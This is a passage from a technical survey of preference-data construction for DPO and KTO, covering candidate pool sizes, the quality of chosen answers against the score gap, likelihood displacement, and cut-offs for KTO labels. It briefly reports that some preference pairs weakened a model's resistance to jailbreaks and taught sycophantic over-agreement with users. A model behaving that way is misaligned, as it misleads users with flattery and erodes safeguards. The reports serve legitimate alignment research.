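In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested pools of 5 to 200 answers and found that pairing the best answer with the worst often gave worse results as the pool grew, even though a larger pool should give better chosen answers and more reliable labels. They used two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B: one after SFT on chat data, and the instruction-tuned version released by the model's developer. The prompts came from UltraFeedback and the scores from the ArmoRM reward model.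 Each DPO run went through the data once.

The win rates of the Llama model after SFT fluctuated without a clear gain, and both Mistral models ended in decline, one of them after a slight rise. The decline was clearest for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for which there are also results with 400 samples:

| Candidates per prompt | 5 | 20 | 60 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate (%) | 45.23 | 46.88 | 42.98 | 43.11 | 42.01 |

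Most of the drop comes between 20 and 60. The raw win rate fell further, from 47.86% with 5 candidates to 42.04% with 400.

To find a better rule, Xiao and colleagues took seven positions in each prompt's 200 scores: the lowest, the highest, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. These give 21 possible pairs, with the higher-scoring answer as the chosen one. They built a dataset for each pairing and trained each of the four models on each dataset, producing 84 policies.

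The best results mostly came from choosing the answer two standard deviations above the mean score and rejecting the one two below. Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 23.75% before DPO to 48.18% with this pairing, but reached only 34.63% when the rejected answer was one standard deviation above the mean, a narrower gap. Even the poor pairings improved every model.

They repeated 11 of the pairings for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples per prompt, and the results show where the problem is. The table gives length-controlled win rates in percent.

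| Rejected answer | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: mean + 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.01 | 39.35 |
| Mean − 2 standard deviations | 49.09 | 50.71 |
| Mean − 1 | 48.27 | 48.41 |
| Mean | 48.21 | 46.79 |
| Mean + 1 | 42.32 | 35.15 |
| Mean + 2 | 28.42 | |

Using the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one does no clear harm. Using the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one lowers results by 7 to 11 points compared with using the answer two standard deviations below the mean. When the chosen answer is the highest-scoring one, rejected answers anywhere between that level and the mean work about equally well. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the drop appears in both columns and again with 200 samples.

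### Why the lowest-scoring answer is a bad choice

Xiao and colleagues suggest that pairing the best output with the worst causes overfitting, because it gave the lowest training loss but not the best model. However, their runs went through the data only once, so the loss on each pair was computed before the model had trained on that pair. The low loss therefore means that the model learned a distinction that also holds for new pairs, rather than memorising individual ones, although that distinction may be easy to learn and not very useful.

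In their appendix, they argue mathematically that the learning signal fades for large $n$. The gap between the highest and lowest of $n$ normally distributed scores grows roughly as $2\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations, which brings $\log\sigma$ of the gap close to its limit. But this calculation uses the reward model's scores in place of DPO's implicit rewards. In DPO, every pair starts with the same weight, whether its score gap is 1 or 10. A fading signal would also leave the model undertrained, which is hard to reconcile with the lowest training loss of all.

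The width of the gap can't fully explain the results in the table. If scores are normally distributed, the highest and lowest of 400 lie about three standard deviations from the mean. Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the one two standard deviations below the mean therefore gives a gap of about five standard deviations, and this pairing reached 49.09%. Pairing the answer two standard deviations above the mean with the lowest gives about the same gap but reached only 39.35%. A long tail of low scores would make the second gap somewhat wider, but the lowest-scoring answer would still be the cause of the worse result.

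A more plausible explanation is that the lowest-scoring of several hundred answers has often failed in an obvious way, such as by repeating itself, switching language or ignoring the question. Learning to avoid such failures quickly lowers the loss, but the model rarely produces them, so its ordinary answers improve little. Reading a sample of the lowest-scoring answers and retraining without the broken ones would test this. Very low scores may also include more of the scorer's mistakes, because an answer whose score is mistakenly low is more likely to be selected as the worst.

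Rarity alone doesn't seem to be the problem. Pace and colleagues found that the best and worst answers became less likely under the generating model as the pool grew, but *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) found that rare rejected answers can be an advantage. The study sampled eight possible rejected programs for each coding prompt from each of five sources and selected either less or more likely ones under the reference model. It kept only prompts where the selected programs were complete, passed the same share of tests and had nearly the same length. Favouring the less likely programs improved the trained model for all five sources. This result doesn't contradict the explanation above, because the unlikely programs were complete, not broken.

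### Choosing a rule for large and small pools

Xiao and colleagues address this by taking the best of all $n$ answers as the chosen one and the worst of five random answers as the rejected one. For prompt A, the chosen answer would still score 8.1, and the rejected one would score 2.3 in five out of eight cases and usually 4.8 in the rest. Under this rule, all four models improved as the pool grew from 5 to 200 answers, except that Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped slightly between 100 and 200. With a second reward model, Skywork, Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved and then levelled off.

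They use the worst of five as a stand-in for a score two standard deviations below the mean, but the worst of five normally distributed scores is on average only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. Using the worst of five probably works because a wide range of rejected answers works, as the results with 400 samples showed.

The gain is modest for the effort. Xiao and colleagues' best-against-−2 pairing reached a length-controlled win rate of 49.1% with 400 samples. An earlier paper had reported 48.2% for the same model using ordinary best-against-worst pairing and five samples, three points more than Xiao and colleagues got when they ran that method themselves. Going from 5 to 200 samples with the −2 pairing means generating and scoring 40 times as many answers, and it made almost no difference outside chat. GSM8K accuracy rose from 76.88% to 77.26%, and TruthfulQA fell from 40.64 to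 39.66.

No other group appears to have repeated the experiment with very large pools. The closest support comes from *AIR* (2025), which sorted pairs by score gap and found that gaps of 2 or 3 points gave better models than smaller or larger gaps. It didn't vary the number of candidates, so it provides little evidence about the lowest-scoring answer in a large pool.

The studies that favour pairing the best answer with the worst are consistent with Xiao and colleagues' findings, because they used smaller pools. If scores are roughly normal, the worst of the 16 candidates in Khaki and colleagues' experiments is on average 1.8 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of the 30 in *ActiveUltraFeedback* is about 2.0 below. At those sizes, pairing best with worst selects nearly the same pairs as the rule that Xiao and colleagues found best. Pace and colleagues saw no decline with up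 to 64 candidates, but they were training reward models, which have to recognise bad answers of every kind.

For up to about 20 candidates, pairing the best answer with the worst is a reasonable default. With larger pools, it is safer to keep the best answer as the chosen one and take the rejected one from answers scoring between the mean and two standard deviations below it.

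## How good the chosen answer must be and how wide the gap

The way candidates are paired determines how good the chosen answers are and how much worse the rejected ones are. Two papers from 2025 reach different conclusions about which matters more. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen answers matters most. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Scott Geng and colleagues conclude that both answers can be poor, as long as one is better than the other.

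### Separating quality from the gap

Pan and colleagues gathered five answers from other models to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and ranked them with a reward model. They then used DPO to train the SFT version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on different combinations of these answers. Before DPO, the model's length-controlled win rate was 12.7%.

| Chosen | Rejected | Average score gap | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
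|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 7.6 | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 4.0 | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 3.3 | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 2.3 | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 5.3 | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 4.4 | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 3.6 | 25.8 |

If the chosen answer is always the best one, rejecting a high-ranking answer instead of the worst one lowers performance by only 2.9 points. If the rejected answer is always the worst one, choosing the best answer instead of a low-ranking one raises performance by 10.7 points, but it also doubles the gap between the chosen and rejected answers.

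To separate the two effects, they built six more datasets:

| Average score of chosen answers | Average score gap | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

When the gap between chosen and rejected answers is nearly constant, better chosen answers raise the win rate by 8.7 points (from 24.3 to 33.0) in one comparison and 7.1 points (from 21.3 to 28.4) in another. When the chosen answers are identical, a wider gap raises it by only 1.4 or 0.8 points. Per point of reward-model score, the win rate rises by 2.3 to 4.0 points with better chosen answers and by 0.3 to 0.9 points with a wider gap. The rejected answers must also improve to keep the gap constant, so the 8.7 and 7.1 points measure the effect of improving both.

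### When DPO reduces to fine-tuning

Pan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why rejected answers may matter little. Suppose the chosen answers stay fixed, and the current policy writes a fresh rejected answer for every training step. Early in training, every pair has a weight close to 0.5, so the rejected answers contribute the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)$ over the policy's own output. That average is zero:

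$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Suppose a policy writes answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time, and has one parameter that makes A more likely as it increases. A small increase in the parameter raises the log-probability of A at a rate of 0.3 and lowers that of B at a rate of 0.7. If the rejected answers come from the policy, 70% of them are A, and each pushes the parameter down with strength 0.3. The other 30% are B, and each pushes it up with strength 0.7. The average push is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in each direction, so the two cancel.

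Only the chosen answers and a small correction remain:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\left(-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\right)$$

The first term in the bracket is the loss for supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers. The second is a mild penalty for moving away from the reference model. The approximation holds when beta is small and the rejected answers are independent of the chosen ones.

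In the experiment, DPO with fresh rejected answers reached a win rate of 37.6% on the UltraFeedback prompts, compared with 35.8% for plain fine-tuning on the same chosen answers. On a second, smaller set of prompts, the win rates were 19.0% and 18.7%. On four other benchmarks, the two methods differed by at most 0.9 points.

The cancellation occurs only if the rejected answers are typical of the policy. If they are the worst of several samples or come from a weaker model, training pushes the policy in a consistent direction, away from them.

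### Learning from two weak answers

Geng and colleagues rely on that push. Their simplest experiment uses the number of bold headings in an answer in place of its quality. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 16,384 examples whose prompts asked for bold sections, then counted the headings it wrote for new prompts.

| Training | Average number of headings |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
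| Fine-tuning on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning on answers with three headings reduced the heading count because the model already wrote about six. Training the model to prefer three headings over two raised the count to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the labels cut the count to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal heading counts left it almost unchanged, which shows that the direction of the preference caused the change.

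Pan and colleagues had called it unreasonable to expect a model to write much better answers than the chosen ones. Their density-ratio formula can't predict this result, because no answer in the data has 81 headings. The model must have generalised from the difference within each pair, and nothing in the data limited how far it went.

The same approach also improves general quality, but by less. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers over those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training with the labels reversed lowered the average to 63.2, and fine-tuning on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7. The 0.4-point gain is small, but it probably doesn't come from DPO training in general, because reversing the labels lowered the score.

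Geng and colleagues ran their main test on Tülu 3 SFT, the model Pan and colleagues trained. The original Tülu 3 recipe collects answers from strong models and uses GPT-4o to score them, which costs about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead took every chosen answer from one small model and every rejected answer from a smaller one, with no scorer.

| Chosen answers from | Rejected answers from | Chosen model's own average | Tülu's average after DPO |
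|---|---|---|---|
| (before DPO) | | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | | | 63.0 |

The averages cover eleven benchmarks. The best small-model pairs matched the original data, even though GPT-4o rated their chosen answers lower (3.98 out of 5, against 4.44). Even answers from a model that scored 11.4 points lower than Tülu helped.

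Fine-tuning on weak answers does harm, however. Geng and colleagues removed the stronger models' answers from UltraFeedback and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the remaining chosen answers, which lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same pairs raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5.

They explain this with a simplified model, logistic regression, in which a student learns to prefer a better teacher's labels over a worse one's. Each teacher is a vector of weights, and the average update points in the direction of the better teacher's vector minus the worse one's, so errors the teachers share cancel. Each teacher's remaining errors point in random directions, and with many dimensions they rarely line up with the student's errors. If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student once there are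 more than 2,000 dimensions. Real models from one family may share errors in less favourable ways, so this shows how such learning can work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

### How much gap is enough

Geng and colleagues next built 21 datasets from all pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The average gap between GPT-4o's scores for the chosen and rejected answers predicted how much Tülu improved, up to a gap of about 0.55 on the five-point scale. Wider gaps gave no further benefit. Raising the quality of the chosen answers helped until they were about as good as Tülu's own, but made little difference after that.

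DPO on two datasets made Tülu worse. Both datasets paired chosen answers from the 72B model with rejected answers from the 32B or 14B model. During training, the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers fell. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the model can write, because training then makes good behaviour less likely.

DPO also learns differences that nobody intended. After training on the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, Tülu's average score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training) dropped from 90.1 to 74.7. The original Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1, so the shared prompts may explain much of the drop. But Qwen 3B, the preferred model, is also easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports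 that such pairs can also teach a model to agree with users too readily.

### Olmo 3 and later tests

The main training recipe for Olmo 3, a family of open models, used the idea by pairing chosen answers from Qwen3-32B with rejected answers from Qwen3-0.6B. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone lowered the model's results on every evaluation task, while DPO on the pairs brought strong gains in mathematics and code. The developers suspect that the model had already seen better answers during SFT and had nothing left to learn by copying. In a test with the 7-billion-parameter model, DPO followed by reinforcement learning also gave better overall results than reinforcement learning straight after SFT.

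Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tried the approach on Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model. In mathematics, training it to prefer a 7-billion-parameter model's answers over a 3-billion-parameter model's worked about as well as training it on pairs of DeepSeek-R1 answers that a checker had sorted into right and wrong. When they replaced the 7-billion-parameter model with stronger ones, results in mathematics hardly changed, but results in science and coding kept improving. The rejected answers always came from the same small model, so better chosen answers also meant a wider gap, and either could explain the gains.

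Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. The preference data for OLMo2-1B-SFT contains answers from many models, ranked by a judge. They replaced those answers with new ones from a single pair of models. The original data raised the average score over four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the single-pair datasets lowered it by an average of 0.14 points.

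Curci and colleagues attribute this to style. If one model always writes the chosen answer, DPO can tell the two apart by any habit that distinguishes their writers. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller one in a share $p_r$. Guessing that the answer with bullet points is the chosen one, and tossing a coin when both or neither have them, is right with probability

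$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r\rvert$$

when $p_c$ is the larger share. With shares of 80% and 30%, that is 75%, and collecting more data from the same two models doesn't change it. In their data, Qwen3-4B wrote a longer answer than Qwen3-0.6B for 82% of prompts. For one pair of models, a simple classifier could separate chosen from rejected answers to mathematics questions perfectly by formatting alone.

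Drawing answers from nine models, still without a judge, improved the average for three of the four trained models. For Gemma2-2B-it, the gain rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the nine-model data also used a different ranking method. The improvement was still much smaller than with the original data, so better rankings or better answers probably matter too. The results also don't explain why a single pair worked so well for Tülu and Olmo 3.

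### Reconciling the two findings

The two 2025 papers differed greatly in how much the model gained from fine-tuning on the chosen answers. In Pan and colleagues' data, fine-tuning on the best UltraFeedback answers raised the win rate from 12.7% to 35.8%, nearly the 36.5% reached by DPO on the best and worst. In the weak UltraFeedback data and in Olmo 3's, fine-tuning on the chosen answers made the model worse, so any gain had to come from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers. Fine-tuning a copy of the model on the chosen answers alone is therefore a useful test of whether a dataset's chosen answers help by themselves.

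The quality of the chosen answers could explain more of the disagreement. Geng and colleagues also found that chosen answers well below the model's own level give smaller gains. Pan and colleagues may have used such answers in some of their weaker sets, but they don't report how their reward model would score Tülu's own answers.

The papers may also agree about the gap. Geng and colleagues saw no benefit from widening it beyond 0.55 marks. In Pan and colleagues' UltraFeedback sets, the narrowest average gap was 1.34 points on the reward model's scale. That may already exceed the equivalent of 0.55 marks, but nobody has converted one scale to the other.

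The size of the quality effect depends partly on the choice of benchmark. Pan and colleagues' main results come from AlpacaEval 2, where scores move a lot, while Geng and colleagues average eleven benchmarks. When Pan and colleagues test on MMLU (a test of general knowledge), IFEval and GSM8K, better chosen answers at a constant gap add 2.0 to 2.3 points on average, and a wider gap with the same chosen answers adds 0.2 to 0.3. Quality still matters more than the gap on these benchmarks, but by a much smaller margin than on AlpacaEval 2.

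The training settings also differed. Geng and colleagues divided each log-ratio by the answer's length in tokens and set beta to 5 or 10. For a 700-token answer, that corresponds to a beta of about 0.007 or 0.014 in the ordinary loss, compared with the 0.1 that Pan and colleagues used. A smaller beta lets the policy move further beyond its examples, although learning rate and training time also matter.

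It is still unclear whether chosen answers far better than the model's own are worth having. Pan and colleagues' results suggest they are, but Geng and colleagues found little benefit.

### When both answers come from the reference model

When a pipeline pairs the best candidate with the worst, sampling more candidates raises both the quality of the chosen answer and the gap between the two. If scores are normally distributed, going from 4 candidates to 16 widens the average gap from 2.1 to 3.5 standard deviations, and half of that increase comes from a better chosen answer. An experiment that changes only the number of candidates therefore can't show whether the higher quality or the wider gap helped.

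Separating the effect of the chosen answer's quality from the effect of the gap requires changing the rejected answer while keeping the chosen one, as Xiao and colleagues did with their pools of 400. They saw little further benefit from widening the gap beyond a moderate size, which is compatible with both papers. A pipeline therefore needs a clear gap, but beyond that, extra effort is more useful for improving the chosen answer.

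The best of a model's own samples is usually better than its typical answer, so it should meet Geng and colleagues' quality floor unless the scorer picks the wrong answer or every candidate fails. If Pan and colleagues are right about quality, an answer from a stronger model could help most when every candidate fails, despite the problems with off-policy data.

The choice of rejected answer also affects how training starts. The policy initially equals the reference model, so the gradient from a rejected answer drawn at random from the model averages to zero, and DPO begins as fine-tuning on the best candidates. Pairing the best candidate with the worst also trains the model to avoid its own failures, because the gradient from the worst candidate doesn't average to zero.

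Generating both answers with the same model removes most of the style problem that Curci and colleagues describe, because any consistent difference in style then has to come from the scoring.

Lee and colleagues tested pairs from a single model, Nemotron-4B, sorted only by whether the final answer was right. Nemotron-8B scored about 71.1% in mathematics before DPO and 73.0% after training to prefer right answers over wrong ones. Training it to prefer wrong answers over right ones also improved its score, and all four combinations of right and wrong answers gave scores between 71.9% and 73.0%. Lee and colleagues infer that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. But swapping the chosen and rejected answers should often have reversed that signal too, so some of the gain may come from a change that all four datasets cause regardless of which answers are preferred.

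### Likelihood displacement

If the two answers are too similar, training can make the chosen answer less likely along with the rejected one. This effect, called likelihood displacement, can happen because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a training step raises an answer's probability when the answer wins its comparisons more often than the policy's current implicit rewards predict. By that condition, an answer that wins every comparison should always become more likely.

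Real models don't always behave this way. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained three models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but this was harmless because the lost probability went to variants such as "yes".

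This happens because a network can't adjust each answer separately. It represents words as vectors, and a word's logit (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities) is the dot product of the word's vector and the network's internal state. Training the network to prefer one word over another moves that state in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. Every other word whose vector points that way also becomes more likely.

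In an invented example, the chosen and rejected words differ only in how negative they are. "Yes" has the value −1, "No" has 1 and "Never" has 2. Preferring "No" over "Never" moves the state in the direction 1 − 2 = −1, towards less negative words. If training moves it by −2, each logit changes by −2 times the word's value.

| Word | Value | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
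|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 1 | 80% | −2 | 12.8% |
| Never (rejected) | 2 | 10% | −4 | 0.2% |
| Yes | −1 | 10% | +2 | 87.0% |

With beta at 0.1, the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.598 because, although both "No" and "Never" lost probability, "Never" lost more. The subtraction cancelled the feature that the two words share, and what remained pointed towards "Yes".

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the vectors that the model computes before predicting each token. If $H^+$ is the sum of these vectors over the chosen answer and $H^-$ the sum over the rejected one, their score is

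$$H^+ \cdot H^- - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

A higher score predicts more displacement. The score is $0.2\,\lVert H^+\rVert^2$ if the two sums point the same way and the rejected one is 20% longer, and $-\lVert H^+\rVert^2$ if they are at right angles. Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, where the groups differed in score. The chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The edit distance between the two answers didn't predict the effect.

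Displacement is often harmless in ordinary chat because a long answer can lose probability to paraphrases that are just as good. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that it also occurs on test prompts, so it can affect answers to questions outside the training set.

Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. They sampled two answers per request from each model and preferred refusals over non-refusals. When both answers were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose between them. The models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. After DPO, refusal rates on the training requests fell instead, from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-it.

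Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised the refusal rate instead. Keeping up to 15% also raised it, but keeping more made it fall again. Adding a fine-tuning term for the chosen answers to the loss also prevented the fall, though it raised refusals less than filtering did.

A minimum score gap may not filter out these pairs, because a reward model can give two refusals quite different scores. When the goal is a particular behaviour, it is safer to require that only the chosen answer shows it. This requirement matters more in later training rounds, when the model's candidate answers are more alike.

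## Turning scores into desirable and undesirable labels for KTO

KTO trains on single answers, so each candidate needs a label based on whether it is good enough, not just whether it beats another answer. Reward models trained on comparisons don't provide an absolute standard for this, because their scores can be offset by an arbitrary amount for each prompt.

### The labelling rules

The table applies several rules to two prompts. Prompt A's candidates scored 8.1, 7.4, 7.2, 6.9, 6.0, 5.8, 4.8 and 2.3. Prompt B is easier, and its candidates scored 9.2, 9.1, 8.9, 8.8, 8.6, 8.5, 8.3 and 7.9. Each cell gives the number of desirable answers, then the number of undesirable ones.

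| Rule | Prompt A | Prompt B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the best-against-worst pair | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| One cut-off for all prompts, at 6.5 | 4 and 4 | 8 and 0 | 12 and 4 |
| A cut-off at each prompt's own median or mean | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 | 8 and 8 |
| Fixed bands (7 or more, 4 or less), middle dropped | 3 and 1 | 8 and 0 | 11 and 1 |
| Each prompt's top two and bottom two, middle dropped | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 4 and 4 |

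Splitting pairs always gives equal numbers of desirable and undesirable labels, but it marks the worst answer to prompt B undesirable despite its score of 7.9. Ethayarajh and colleagues called the method naive for this reason. Splitting also produces contradictory labels when a pipeline keeps several pairs per prompt. The 13 pairs for prompt A with a score gap of at least 2 become 26 KTO rows. There, the answers that scored 6.0 and 5.8 each appear once as desirable and once as undesirable, and the one that scored 4.8 appears once as desirable and four times as undesirable. With equal weights, two opposite labels on one answer cancel exactly. Labeling the answers directly is better than splitting overlapping pairs.

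For feedback in the form of scores, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggested a threshold, with more weight on extreme scores. They left both ideas untested.

The cut-off for each prompt can be the mean or the median of its scores. Both give the same labels for prompts A and B, but they give different labels when one answer is very bad. If prompt A's worst answer had scored −2, the mean would fall from 6.1 to 5.5 and two more answers would become desirable, while the median would stay the same. When scores are coarse, the median can leave no answer above the cut-off. For example, prompt B's scores round to six 9s and two 8s, so the median is 9.

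Dropping answers with middling scores avoids labelling those near the boundary between desirable and undesirable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* does this with star ratings, treating four or five stars as good and one or two as bad. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) uses cut-offs of 7 and 4 on scores from several evaluators and limits how much the evaluators may disagree. Only 3.45% of candidates pass, so 10,000 training examples would require about 290,000 candidates. The selected desirable answers score 9.23 on average, and the undesirable ones 2.42.

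An automatic checker needs no cut-off, since pass and fail are already labels. A team can also define each label in writing. For a search agent, *Bathys* (2026) counts an attempt as desirable if it is complete, uses its tools correctly, and gives an answer that the retrieved evidence supports. Undesirable attempts include wrong or empty answers, timeouts, unsupported conclusions, and searching after the agent has enough evidence. Most of these faults can be seen in a single attempt, which makes them suitable for KTO.

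### What the labels teach the policy

A single cut-off of 6.5 labels every answer to prompt B desirable but only half the answers to prompt A, so the labels partly reflect how easy each prompt is. DPO compares two answers to the same prompt, so the prompt's difficulty cancels out. It doesn't cancel out in KTO, which compares every log-ratio in a batch with the same reference point $z_0$, regardless of prompt.

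How much harm this does depends on the mix of labels within each prompt. Suppose the answers are a random sample from the reference model, and a share $p$ of them is desirable. At the first training step, every log-ratio is zero and $z_0$ is zero, so all answers get equal weight. The gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$ also averages to zero over the policy's own answers, as in the case where DPO reduces to fine-tuning. With both class weights at 1, the average push from one prompt is therefore

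$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \frac{\beta}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big|\,\text{desirable}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big|\,\text{undesirable}\big]\Big)$$

At first, KTO compares the average desirable answer with the average undesirable answer to the same prompt. It weights this comparison by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of answers that are desirable. The weight is 0.25 when half the answers are desirable, 0.09 when 90% are, and zero when all or none are. KTO accepts prompts whose candidates all pass or all fail, but on average they contribute nothing to the first step. Prompt B is one of these under a cut-off of 6.5.

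Later in training, prompts with only one label do have an effect, and it differs between the two labels. With $r$ for the log-ratio, its average over answers from the reference model is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,y)\big] = -\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big) \le 0$$

and it reaches zero only when the policy matches the reference model on that prompt. Desirable labels push this average up, so a prompt with nothing but desirable answers pulls the policy back towards the reference model. That is mostly harmless for an easy prompt such as B, where the model already does well. Undesirable labels push the average down, and any change to the policy does that, including a change for the worse. A hard prompt whose answers all fall below the cut-off therefore drives the policy away from its current answers without indicating what to write instead.

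These results describe averages over many samples. A real dataset has only a few answers per prompt, and over several epochs the policy can fit the labels on prompt B by memorising those eight answers, making other equally good answers less likely.

Using prompt B's own median avoids labelling all its answers desirable, but it labels four good answers undesirable. The desirable answers still score higher than the undesirable ones, so training moves towards the better half. However, the formula gives prompts A and B the same factor of 0.25, although the two halves differ by an average of 2.7 points for prompt A and only 0.7 for prompt B. If the scorer's errors are about as large as the differences between prompt B's answers, many of prompt B's labels are close to random.

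The undesirable examples can also share too much with the desirable ones. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapted a model to individual users by marking a user's own past texts desirable and other people's texts undesirable. On all five tasks, KTO's outputs had less single-word overlap with the user's real texts than those of plain fine-tuning. On two tasks, KTO also did worse than the model it started from. Ma and colleagues attribute this to training penalising features that both groups of texts shared. KTO did worse still when they took the undesirable texts from the most similar users. However, the desirable and undesirable texts in that study were written for different prompts. When both labels occur on the same prompt, as with prompt B's median, much of the effect of these shared features cancels out.

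A pipeline could combine the two cut-offs by marking an answer desirable if it scores above both its prompt's median and a fixed cut-off, marking it undesirable if it scores below both, and dropping the rest. With a fixed cut-off of 6.5, prompt A keeps its four desirable and four undesirable answers. Prompt B keeps four desirable answers and loses the other four, so no good answer is labelled undesirable. No study appears to have tested this rule.

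### What a binary label leaves out

A label doesn't record how far an answer was from the cut-off. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, one can calculate how much of their variance the label captures:

| Rule | Variance captured |
|---|---|
| Top half desirable, bottom half undesirable | 64% |
| Top quarter desirable, the rest undesirable | 54% |
| Top tenth desirable, the rest undesirable | 34% |
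| Top quarter desirable, bottom quarter undesirable, middle dropped | 87% of the variance among the answers kept |

An uneven cut in the scores loses more information than an even one because the larger group mixes very different answers. Dropping the middle-scoring answers loses less information per answer kept, but it halves the data.

Weighting each answer by its distance from the cut-off restores some of this information. With a fixed cut-off, however, it also increases the effect of differences in difficulty between prompts. At a cut-off of 6.5, prompt B's answers would carry 83% of all the desirable weight. Measuring the distance from each prompt's own mean works better. The distances above and below a mean have the same total, so the two labels balance within every prompt. Prompt B's total weight is then a quarter of prompt A's, and its four good answers that are labelled undesirable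 get little weight. The settings in Hugging Face's TRL library apply one weight to each label, so weighting individual answers requires changing the loss.

Keeping the scores instead of converting them to binary labels may not help, though the evidence comes from a different loss. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, developed PRO, which can train on pairs, binary labels or scores. They used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback. With two answers per prompt, the model averaged 38.3 over six benchmarks when trained on binary labels and 38.2 when trained on scores. Scores on all four available answers gave 39.1, so the small gain came from using more answers rather than from the scores.

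If a judge keeps a middle grade, as Cole recommends, a KTO pipeline can drop the answers that receive it instead of marking them undesirable.

### Where to put the cut-off

No study appears to have trained KTO on the same set of scored samples with several cut-offs. The closest test, in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025), used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to estimate preferences as a vector. The model earned a reward of 1 when the similarity between its estimate and the true vector exceeded a cut-off, and 0 otherwise.

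| Threshold | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result after PPO | 55.3 | 42.0 | 33.7 | 4.3 |

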